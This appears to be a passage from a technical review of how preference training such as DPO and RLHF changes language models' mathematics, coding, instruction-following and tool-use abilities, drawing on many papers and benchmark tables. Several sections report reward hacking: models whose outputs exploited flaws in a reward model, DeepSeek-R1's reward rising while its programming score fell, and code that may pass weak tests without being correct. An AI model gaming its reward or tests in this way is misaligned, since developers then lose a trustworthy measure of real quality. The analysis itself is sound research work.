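$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

In one experiment, researchers removed the division by length and left the rest unchanged, including the margin $\gamma$, which is how far the chosen answer should lead the rejected one. The model began to produce long, repetitive text.

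Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −1. Dividing each answer's total log-probability by its length gives both a score of −1. Without the division, the scores are −200 and −100. The chosen answer then starts with a much lower score, so training pushes hard to make long text more probable. In the trained models, the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.34 with the division and 0.82 without it.

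Removing the division lowered the Arena-Hard score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 16.6 to 9.4. The SFT model had scored only 1.3, so preference training without the division still made the answers more attractive to the judge. A model can evidently become more repetitive while doing better on a preference test. Whether preference training makes outputs orderly depends on the loss function as well as the preferences.

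DPO can nonetheless bring large gains in mathematics. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied it to two SFT models, using versions of UltraFeedback. Mistral 7B's average on six benchmarks rose from 55.59 to 59.30. Most of that gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 18.5 to 34.9, while the other five benchmarks rose by an average of 1.2 points. Llama 3 8B started with a much higher GSM8K score, which rose from 68.7 to 74.2.

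The standard errors are about 1.4 points or less, so these gains are too large to be noise. But a model that scores 18.5 on grade-school problems may be failing for reasons other than weak arithmetic. It might skip steps, or put its answer somewhere the grading program doesn't check. Rescoring the same outputs with a grader that accepts any format would show how much of the gain came from a change in answer format.

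Even with the same pairs, the choice of algorithm mattered a great deal. After training with other methods related to DPO, Mistral 7B scored between 28.7 and 39.3 on GSM8K. The best result came from Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TBPO, which compares the two answers token by token. Its loss covers only as many tokens as the shorter answer has, so it never directly penalises the end of a long, rambling rejected answer. Its gain must come from something else, perhaps better choices early in the solution.

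### Which comparisons help?

Ivison and colleagues also trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each of 14 sets of comparisons. Seven sets raised the reasoning score, six lowered it and one left it unchanged, with scores ranging from 46.0 to 50.9. Coding improved with seven sets and got worse with the other seven. The best coding score was 1.5 points above the SFT model's, and the worst was 7.4 points below it.

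Preference data on technical subjects did not always improve technical skills. The coding score fell by 5.5 points after training on 500,000 comparisons based on user votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. PRM800k, a mathematics dataset, raised reasoning by 1.9 points, less than the 3.1 points from UltraFeedback's general comparisons. But PRM800k was much smaller, with about 7,000 pairs to UltraFeedback's 61,000.

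UltraFeedback also allowed a cleaner test, because each of its answers has an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Ranking the answers by the average of the separate scores instead of the overall score raised reasoning from 48.8 to 50.9 but lowered coding from 46.5 to 45.9. Better judgements of the same answers may therefore help with reasoning, although a gain of about 2 points from a single run is weak evidence.

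Newer models gave more encouraging results. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets by training the same two SFT models on each with the same DPO settings. The table shows the change from the SFT model in points. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Qwen 2.5 7B: GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
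|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +3.3 | +10.6 | +9.3 | +5.6 | +6.9 | +7.8 |
| ORPO | +5.8 | +8.3 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +5.7 | +6.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +2.3 | +6.7 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +3.4 |
| HelpSteer | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.2 | +3.0 | +12.8 | +1.0 | +0.1 | +11.9 |

All 30 changes are positive, but many of them are not side effects, because the preference datasets include mathematics and code. Mathematics makes up 29% of the ORPO dataset, which shares its name with a training method. Djuhera and colleagues report TuluDPO's mathematics share as 17% in one place and 5.3% in another, and its coding share as 12.7%. Even UltraFeedback contains some code. The datasets also differ greatly in size, so the comparison changes several things at once.

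The programming gains are less certain for the Llama model than for Qwen. Llama scored slightly below its SFT checkpoint on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, after training on ORPO, UltraFeedback or HelpSteer. It may have learned to write code that passes the simpler tests but still fails on unusual inputs. Qwen improved on both versions.

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels with a separate reward model. In every dataset except the code pairs, its rankings matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. They then built a cleaner mixture, UltraMix, by keeping well-written prompts and pairs on which the reward model's ranking matched the label. Both models scored higher on mathematics and HumanEval when trained on UltraMix than on TuluDPO, even though UltraMix is 30% smaller.

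Near the end, the paper reports that adding 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning to a mixture of 187,000 improved both models on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval by 0.8 to 1.6 points. However, the published figures are inconsistent. The share of information-seeking pairs rises from 33.4% to 38.7%, which would take about 11,000 extra pairs, so either the shares are wrong or more than those 3,000 pairs changed. If only those pairs changed, the gains would be striking evidence of transfer from general queries.

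### Learning from the gap between two answers

Preference pairs can improve a model even when the preferred answers are mediocre. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of either. To test this, the researchers applied DPO to the Tülu 3 8B SFT model, with chosen answers from smaller models and rejected answers from even weaker ones. Training on the best of these datasets worked about as well as training on Tülu 3's own preference data (the average score was 0.4 points higher), even though the chosen answers in Tülu 3's data came from much stronger models.

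In one experiment, the Tülu model's GSM8K score rose by 5.5 points even though the chosen answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, which is worse at GSM8K. Imitating a weaker model should not make a stronger one better at arithmetic, but training on the contrast between chosen and rejected answers can. The model might have learned to take correct steps or only to write finished, well-organised solutions, since a weaker model tends to fall short on both.

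The Allen Institute for AI used this idea in *Olmo 3* (2025), its open model family, when most developers of open reasoning models were leaving out preference training. The Olmo researchers found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made their thinking model worse. The model improved when they instead used DPO on pairs that matched the same kind of trace with a much poorer one.

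This stage was meant to improve reasoning, so its gains are not side effects, but they show that comparisons can teach a model something that examples no longer can. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which reuses pairs made for Olmo 3, the poorer traces came from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size of the stronger one. Such a small model probably loops and drifts more, and also makes more mistakes. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by training only on pairs in which both traces finish without repetition. If reasoning still improved, the model would have to be learning more than how to finish without repeating itself.

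A quality gap between chosen and rejected answers is not enough on its own. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares a mixed preference dataset with five single-pair datasets, in each of which one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. For Qwen2 1.5B, the mixed dataset raised the average score on seven benchmarks by 3.18 points, while the single-pair datasets raised it by an average of 0.55 points. On GSM8K, the mixed dataset added 3.6 points and the single-pair datasets added nothing.

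A wider gap between the models writing the chosen and rejected answers didn't help either. With rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B, chosen answers from Qwen3 32B raised the average by 0.17 points, and those from the much smaller Qwen3 4B raised it by 0.15. When the same two models write every pair, DPO can lower its loss by learning any difference between them, including phrases that one model uses more often but that have nothing to do with quality. Using answers from a mix of models makes this shortcut less useful. Olmo 3's success suggests that the problem is smaller for long reasoning traces or larger models, though no one has tested this directly.

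A loss of accuracy after DPO can look like an alignment tax but come from a technical fault in training. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Its developers' first DPO run left it less accurate than the SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe caused no loss in an ordinary model. The mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the subnetworks had been set up for much larger training updates. After the developers switched them off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved reasoning.

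### Choosing the practice prompts

The results of RLHF also depend on the training prompts. Wang and colleagues took theirs from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also left out mathematics prompts, which had seemed to lower AIME scores slightly.

Ivison and colleagues, by contrast, found that PPO improved mathematics further when the training prompts resembled the test, though overall performance changed little. The difficulty of the problems may explain the disagreement. A reward model can probably judge a grade-school solution far better than a competition proof, so training on mathematics prompts might help at the grade-school level but mislead the model at the competition level.

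Shen and colleagues added five million prompts to an original set of one million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the language model's output above the reference answer. The researchers read these outputs and found that many were worse than the reference answers and had exploited flaws in the reward.

They therefore kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts in each subject. On the harder version of their own test set, this raised their larger model's score from 28.0 to 30.8 in science and mathematics and from 48.5 to 49.5 in coding. Training on code first, then adding mathematics and finally everything else, brought the scores to 31.9 and 50.7. In a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts lowered overall performance.

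The mode used in training can also affect results. Wang and colleagues trained their unified 8B model in thinking mode only, in non-thinking mode only, or with half of each batch in each mode. They tested all three versions in thinking mode, and the half-and-half version did best overall on Arena-Hard, mathematics and programming. That version was trained in thinking mode on only half as many prompts as the thinking-only version, so some of what it learned from direct answers must have carried over. One possible reason is that the reward model is given the model's entire output in non-thinking mode, which makes it clearer what earned the score. NVIDIA reversed the choice to split batches in Nemotron-Cascade 2.

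Across these experiments, preference training helps technical work most when the reward reflects real quality, the model learns from its own new answers, and the prompts have answers the reward can assess. Reward quality seems to matter more for mathematics, where a better reward model added 3 to 5 points in the most favourable comparisons. For programming, the clearer difference was between new answers and stored pairs, mainly because training on stored pairs so often made performance worse.

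## Losses after preference training and what reduced them

### The alignment tax in early chat models

OpenAI's researchers encountered the alignment tax while building InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they report that RLHF made the model worse on some public language benchmarks, which test skills such as reading comprehension and translation. To repair the damage, they kept training on ordinary text during RLHF. The objective became

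$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\gamma$ sets how much such text counts. The last term rewards the model for still predicting that text well. It covers a gap in the KL penalty, which compares the model with its starting point only on the prompts used in RLHF. If few of those prompts ask for a translation, the KL penalty does little to protect translation.

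Adding the extra term barely changed labellers' preferences, although the larger models did slightly worse with it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked how a model's abilities changed during preference training. They started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model already fine-tuned on instructions. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept worsening. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, as one would expect if accuracy rises with reward only up to a point.

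They then compared ways to limit the loss, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters and keeping the outputs close to the old model's. Every method preserved more of the old skills but gave up some reward. Averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. With $\theta_0$ as the parameters before RLHF and $\theta$ as those after it, the averaged model uses

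$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

If RLHF moved a parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, then $\alpha=0.4$ sets it to 0.24.

A halfway model may keep most of the reward gain with much less loss of old skills. Suppose the loss grows with $\alpha^2$, and the share of the reward gain still missing is $(1-\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha=0.5$, the model keeps 75% of the reward gain with 25% of the loss. At $\alpha=0.3$, it keeps 51% of the gain with 9% of the loss.

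The same reasoning could favour stopping early, so it doesn't explain why averaging did better. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text. If each feature sometimes fails, a model that draws on both sets should fail less often. This should help most where the old and new tasks need similar features. In their experiments, averaging only the lower layers, which handle more basic features of language, improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. They therefore developed a version of averaging that chooses a different $\alpha$ for each group of layers.

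They also tested replaying pretraining data, much as OpenAI had done. Even with four times as much replayed data as RLHF data, replay did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. The replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, so it probably missed much of what the model could forget.

These results come from models that did not write long reasoning traces, and the tests were far easier than competition mathematics. So the results are a poor guide to the size of any loss in current models, but the remedies are still relevant. For example, NVIDIA merged checkpoints when it built Llama-Nemotron.

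### Small losses in reasoning models

The South Korean company NAVER reports in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) that applying RLHF after training with verifiable rewards caused a "slight degradation" in its model's reasoning, but it gives no figures. NAVER then combined the two kinds of training by including prompts of both types in every batch, and reports that this kept the benefits of both.

The KL penalty may have contributed to the loss. NAVER used no penalty during training with verifiable rewards, but applied one of 0.1 during RLHF to keep the model near its SFT checkpoint, which came before the training with verifiable rewards. If NAVER used the same reference when it ran the stages in sequence, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards that checkpoint's weaker reasoning instead of protecting what it had since gained.

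*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, reports a similar loss. The team tested its 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages of training. The table shows the model's scores in thinking mode.

| Benchmark | After reasoning stage | After SFT to add non-thinking mode | After general stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
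| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |

Preference training can account for very little of the 2.4-point AIME loss. The model lost 1.9 of those points during SFT, before the general stage began, even though it had written the thinking examples for SFT itself. This fits the earlier evidence that stored answers offer limited protection against forgetting. The remaining 0.5 points are well within the noise for a 30-question exam. The general stage also lowered LiveCodeBench by 1.5 points, which could be noise too.

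Preference training was only part of the general stage, which covered more than 20 kinds of task and used three types of reward: rules that a program can check, a model's comparison of the response with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on so many kinds of task weakened the model's specialised skills on hard problems. They accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

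With thinking mode off, the general stage instead raised the AIME 2024 score from 28.5 to 31.0 and the GPQA Diamond score from 50.4 to 54.6. The model had much more room to improve in this mode because its direct answers were far less accurate. Whether such a stage helps or hurts reasoning may therefore depend on how well the model already reasons in the mode being tested.

### Why DeepSeek kept preference rewards brief

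The final reinforcement-learning stage in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward. In one reported training run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell.

This is strong evidence that training too long on preference rewards can make a model worse at programming. The helpfulness reward model was trained only on non-reasoning questions and scored only the final summary of each answer, so training on general queries seems to have hurt performance on contest problems.

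The released model doesn't show such damage. Over the whole final stage, its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, its AIME 2024 score from 78.1 to 79.8 and its Codeforces rating from 1,746 to 2,029. But the model also received rewards for correct mathematics and working code during this stage, so the 400 steps of preference rewards may not have caused the improvement in reasoning.

By contrast, about 800 steps of RLHF improved Nemotron-Cascade's contest programming by around 10 points. Differences in starting point and reward may help explain this. DeepSeek-R1 had already been through large-scale training on checkable problems, whereas the Nemotron-Cascade models had only been through SFT. Guo and colleagues also chose preference pairs so that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, which discourages a bias towards long answers but also makes the reward model less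 likely to penalise rambling. Nemotron-Cascade's 12,000-token limit penalised it directly.

DeepSeek's models sometimes mixed English and Chinese in their reasoning, so the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. They also tested this reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language mixing grew worse without the reward and stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Making reasoning easier to read can therefore weaken some abilities, even when no preference model is involved. Nemotron-Cascade penalised language mixing much more harshly, so any resulting losses must have been smaller than the gains from the rest of that stage.

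### Why NVIDIA changed the order

The original Nemotron-Cascade trained on verifiable instructions only after RLHF. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, published in March 2026, reverses that order. It trains for about 180 steps on verifiable instructions, then about 70 on science questions, tool use and structured output, then 40 to 50 on learning from teacher models, all before RLHF.

NVIDIA changed the order so that training on strict instructions came before RLHF. The instruction training could make answers less appealing to people, and RLHF could then correct this, since RLHF with the new generative reward model hardly affected instruction-following. The early instruction stage also produced a strong teacher for the later distillation. NVIDIA attributes the change in order to better SFT data and a wider range of training tasks, and doesn't recommend this order for every model.

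NVIDIA also used much less RLHF than before. It lasted about 30 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, for a total of roughly 61,000 answers, compared with about 800,000 for the original models. NVIDIA also added a KL penalty of 0.03 to preserve skills in other areas, although it used no such penalty in several earlier and later stages.

NVIDIA ran RLHF only in thinking mode. Including non-thinking answers made training converge better and raised some scores slightly, but it damaged instruction-following so badly that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

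### Restoring lost skills from earlier checkpoints

The learning-from-teachers stage is a form of on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model evaluates every token. For each token $y_t$ that follows the text $s_t$, the student receives the credit

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the credit is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student gives it 40%, the credit is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so it can't identify the step where the reasoning went wrong.

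This credit, summed over an answer and averaged over the student's outputs, equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$. Distillation thus works like a KL penalty without a reward, but with a different reference model for each subject. The teacher for mathematics can be the SFT checkpoint even if that checkpoint follows instructions poorly. This avoids the problem NAVER may have had, where one reference model lacked a skill that later training had added.

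NVIDIA compared distillation with ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting checkpoint.

| Test | Start | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.9 | 91.0 (25 steps) | 92.0 (30 steps) |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 71.5 | 80.7 (160 steps) | 85.5 (52 steps) |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 40.6 | 71.2 (160 steps) | 71.0 (52 steps) |

The difference on AIME is less than one question, so it is weak evidence. The Arena-Hard results are more convincing, but the comparison leaves out the teacher's own training. The teacher for human preferences had already been trained with RLHF, and the student only had to copy it. Distillation is therefore better suited to combining or restoring skills than to creating them.

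### Strict instruction-following

The largest losses in the developers' reports are in strict instruction-following. Llama-Nemotron's IFEval score fell during preference training, and the three Nemotron-Cascade models lost 14 to 21 points.

IFEval's prompts resemble the general queries used in RLHF, but its scoring checks only whether a response follows the instructions literally. A clear summary of 210 words may get a high score from a reward model, but it fails a 200-word limit. In mathematics, an extra sentence after a correct solution usually doesn't change the score.

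The scoring also magnifies small lapses. Under IFEval's strict measure, an answer passes only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. On prompts with two instructions, a model that obeys each one 90% of the time, independently, passes 81%. If that rate falls to 75%, the model passes 56%.

However, people do care about explicit instructions. OpenAI's labellers found that InstructGPT satisfied the constraints in a prompt more often than GPT-3 did. Some of that improvement may have come from SFT, but it still suggests that the conflict comes more from reward models that give literal instructions too little weight than from human preferences.

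Developers have repaired or avoided the loss in several ways:

- In the original Nemotron-Cascade, training on verifiable instructions came after RLHF and also used a reward model. This restored obedience, though the 8B thinking model's mathematics scores slipped slightly.
- In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, instructions came first. The model scored 83.1 on IFBench after that stage and 82.9 at the end of training, so it kept nearly everything it had learned.
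- Alibaba rewarded instruction-following and human preferences in the same stage, and IFEval rose by 6.6 points.
- DeepSeek included instruction-following data in its final SFT and reinforcement-learning stages. IFEval rose by 5.2 points during the last of these.

It's unclear which of NVIDIA's changes mattered most. A generative reward model can write out whether an answer meets a word limit before scoring it, which might reduce the conflict. But the new RLHF stage was also shorter, used a KL penalty and left out non-thinking answers. The damage from non-thinking answers suggests the better reward model alone did not remove the conflict.

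### The "Safety Tax" study

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a much larger loss from safety training in *Safety Tax*. They trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, put short, fixed reasoning before every refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning traces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each reasoning test and the percentage of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

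| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Average reasoning accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal, below its level before the reasoning training. With SafeChain, it fell to 56.3%.

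These results provide little evidence about the effects of preference training, because Huang and colleagues used SFT, without comparisons or a reward model. They trained for five passes through the same 1,000 examples. DirectRefusal trained the model to imitate a very short reasoning trace every time, so the model may have learned to stop thinking early. SafeChain's longer traces did much less damage, which supports this explanation.

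Losses may also be smaller when the training examples resemble the model's own writing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA after training on SafeChain, whose traces came from a larger relative of that model. With the same training, s1.1-32B lost 7 points and LIMO-32B lost 8.

Training can damage reasoning without making a model safer. When LIMO-32B lost those 8 points, its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

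Huang and colleagues modelled their procedure on DeepSeek-R1's, in which safety training follows reasoning training. But DeepSeek's final stage used reinforcement learning that continued to reward correct reasoning alongside safety, and the model's reasoning scores did not fall. The Safety Tax results are better read as evidence that training a model to imitate short refusals can harm reasoning than as an estimate of how much RLHF harms it.

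### Order, strength or overlap?

Only some developers report losses, possibly because recipes differ in when preference training takes place, how strong it is, and how much its prompts and rewards overlap with other skills.

| Model | Earlier training | Known strength of preference training | Other rewards in the same stage | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade | SFT only | About 800 steps, no KL penalty | None for correct maths or code | Programming up by about 10 points, maths slightly up |
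| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning stage, then SFT | 400 steps | Correct maths and code | Slightly up over the whole stage |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning stage, then SFT | – | Instructions and formats | Slightly down |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK, first attempt | Verifiable rewards | – | None | Slightly down |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Verifiable rewards, then distillation | About 30 steps, KL penalty of 0.03 | None | No loss reported |
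| Rufus-Air | Six reinforcement-learning stages | 29 steps | None | No clear change |

The order of training stages affects how much a model can gain or lose from preference training. SFT alone may leave many flaws to correct, while long training on checkable problems leaves fewer flaws and more specialised skill to damage. This fits Nemotron-Cascade's gains and NAVER's loss. But RLHF also came late in Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Rufus-Air without clear harm to reasoning.

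The small amount of preference training could explain those exceptions, since both models had only about 30 steps of RLHF. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, where programming performance fell within a single run as the preference reward kept rising. Comparing points within one run avoids most of the differences between laboratories.

The largest loss was in Nemotron-Cascade's IFEval scores, which fell during the same RLHF stage that improved its programming. Neither order nor strength can explain the difference, because both skills went through the same number of steps at the same point in training. The difference came from the reward, which reinforced habits that helped with programming but conflicted with following instructions literally.

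Training on similar prompts risks losses only when it rewards incompatible behaviour. When Alibaba trained a model on instructions and preferences together, instruction-following improved because the model was also rewarded for following instructions. Conflicting rewards explain the large losses in instruction-following better than the small ones in reasoning, some of which may be noise.

No developer has varied these features one at a time. A direct test would start from a model already trained with verifiable rewards and apply 30, 400 or 800 steps of RLHF. One set of runs would use only general queries, and another would add mathematics problems with verifiable rewards to every batch. If reasoning declined only in the longer runs without those problems, developers could prevent the loss by continuing to reward correct reasoning, as NAVER did.

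## Tool use and multi-step agents

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, has to deal with the results of its own actions, whereas a model solving a mathematics problem only has to produce the right output. Preference training could help an agent keep to its task over many steps. It could also teach habits that do little harm in a chat but are dangerous in a model that can delete files.

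Developers often group very different tasks under "tool use" or "agents". The tasks differ mainly in how many decisions they leave to the model.

| Task | What the model decides | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Function call | Which function to call and with what arguments, or whether to call none | Most of BFCL |
| Code repair in a fixed procedure | Which files look faulty and how to change them, while a program controls the order of steps | SWE-bench Verified with the Agentless procedure |
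| Long interaction | Each action, after seeing the result of the previous one | PinchBench, ToolEmu, the multi-turn part of BFCL |

Few developers publish results on tool-use and multi-step tasks from just before and after preference training. One reason may be that developers of agents often skip this stage, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training.

### Function calls

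NVIDIA credits RLHF with improving function calling in its 49-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model, but most of its published scores reflect the combined effect of several training stages. The table also includes scores from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 Instruct models, which answer without a long reasoning trace. The two developers used different versions of BFCL, so only the changes in score are comparable.

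| Model | Training between the two scores | BFCL before | BFCL after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron 8B, thinking on | Preference training | 62.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B, thinking off | Preference training | 62.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron 49B, thinking on | Instruction and preference training, merging | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron 49B, thinking off | Instruction and preference training, merging | 62.5 | 73.9 |
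| Llama-Nemotron 253B, thinking on | Reasoning, instruction and preference training | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron 253B, thinking off | Reasoning, instruction and preference training | 74.9 | 73.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | DPO | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | DPO | 57.0 | 58.6 |

The only large change is the 49B model's gain of 11.4 points with thinking mode off. After SFT, it had scored 10.8 points lower with thinking off than with it on. The 8B and 253B models had no such gap, so the 49B checkpoint probably had a specific fault, such as writing its calls in the wrong format. *Llama-Nemotron* doesn't show which later stage fixed the fault. The instruction-following stage is at least as likely as RLHF to have fixed it, since a function call has to follow a strict format.

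The other changes are close to noise. *ProCredit* (2026) provides a rough basis for comparison. It trained models on tasks in simulated apps and used BFCL to check whether function calling had suffered. Scores moved by less than 1 point on single-turn calls and less than 2 points on multi-turn calls, which the paper considered comparable to the variation between repeated training runs.

In *Olmo 3*, the DPO stage raised the 32B model's math and coding scores much more than its tool-use score. Its BFCL score rose by 1.6 points, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 12.7 to 35.2 and its score on an older version of LiveCodeBench rose from 35.4 to 49.6. The preference data included mathematics and code but none of the tool-use prompts from SFT, and very little of what the model learned about technical problems improved its function calls.

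Preference training can also make function calling slightly worse. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven finished chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families using 126,000 preference pairs, 40% on law or medicine and the rest general. After DPO on the legal mixture, tool use was mostly stable, but the Qwen models lost an average of 5.3% of their original score, mainly because they failed at calls that depended on earlier turns. SFT caused a similar loss of 7.2% in the Llama models.

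### Knowing when not to call a tool

BFCL includes requests that none of the available functions can serve, so the correct response is to call none of them. Preference training may be a poor way to teach models to do this.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on data that included near-miss cases. On one set of requests, the DPO model recognised unsuitable tools 69.2% of the time, and the SFT model did so 89.6% of the time. That difference accounts for more than half of the 4.3-point gap between their average scores on nine parts of BFCL. The two models were almost equally good at choosing one function from several (95.5% for DPO and 95.0% for SFT).

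*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) applied DPO to conversations in which a model should call a tool, ask for a missing detail or decline. Some models became worse at declining than they had been after SFT alone, probably because declining made up only about 14% of the data. But a 3.1-billion-parameter model that had not fully learned to decline during SFT did learn it from the preference pairs.

The preference data in both studies was about tools. General queries rarely include a case where using a tool would be wrong, so a model has little chance to learn from them when not to use one. If judges reward visible effort, training on them might even encourage unnecessary tool calls.

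### Repairing code inside a fixed procedure

The evidence on code repair is better. In Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues tested their models on SWE-bench Verified just before and after RLHF, averaging results over four attempts at each of the 500 problems.

| Model | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B thinking | 30.2 | 33.3 | +3.1 |
| 8B unified | 26.1 | 28.2 | +2.1 |
| 14B thinking | 34.5 | 38.8 | +4.3 |

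Under the assumptions used earlier for AIME, a difference on this test must be at least about 2.7 points to be distinguishable from noise. Both thinking models improved by more than that, and the unified model improved by less. Because all three improved, a small real gain is likely.

The gain in correct repairs is much smaller than the same models' gain of around 10 points in contest programming. Part of the difference comes from the lower starting scores on repair. In relative terms, correct repairs rose by 8 to 12% and correct contest solutions by 15 to 19%. A repair can also fail in more ways. For example, if the model picks the wrong file, a more orderly attempt to fix that file achieves nothing.

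These results provide little evidence about agents that plan their own work, because the Agentless procedure splits each repair into fixed steps. The model names the files likely to contain the fault, receives their contents in a single prompt and writes a patch that changes only the necessary lines. It never has to decide whether to open another file, run a test or give up on an approach. Each step resembles a long programming question, which may be why the gain from contest programming partly carried over.

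Later training stages also mattered more on SWE-bench Verified than in contest programming. RLHF accounted for 2.1 of the 11.1 points gained by the 8B unified model, and 4.3 of the 8.6 points gained by the 14B model. The last stage was reinforcement learning on code repair itself.

Wang and colleagues report function-calling scores only for their finished models. On BFCL, the unified Nemotron-Cascade models scored 64.4 at 8B and 67.5 at 14B, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models of the same sizes, built on the same base models, scored 68.1 and 70.4. The Nemotron-Cascade models were much better than the Qwen3 models at contest programming, so a training recipe can greatly improve coding without producing equally strong tool use. Nemotron-Cascade's reinforcement learning had no stage for function calls, which the models learned only during SFT.

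### Long interactions before and after a preference stage

Nanbeige 4.2-3B had the largest measured gain on an agent test, rising almost 20 points on PinchBench-V2 over its two preference-tuning stages. This was about three times its gain in contest programming. The second stage, which used mainly general queries, accounted for 4.4 of those 20 points.

We would expect this result if preference training makes trajectories more orderly. A loop or a badly formatted step can ruin a long task at any point, so removing these faults should help long tasks most. But the result comes from one small model, and its reward model was designed to favour orderly trajectories.

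*Olmo 3* provides two further comparisons. The Allen Institute gave its Instruct models search tools and up to ten turns to answer each question.

| Test | 7B before DPO | 7B after DPO | 32B before DPO | 32B after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 (questions about scientific papers) | 38.0 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 85.3 |

The LitQA2 gains amount to about four questions out of 75. A score near 50% on so few questions has a standard error of almost 6 points in a single run. The 7B model's score fell back to 38.2 after the next stage of training. The SimpleQA gains may come partly from better recall, since both models also improved by 4 to 5 points on PopQA, a set of factual questions they answered without tools.

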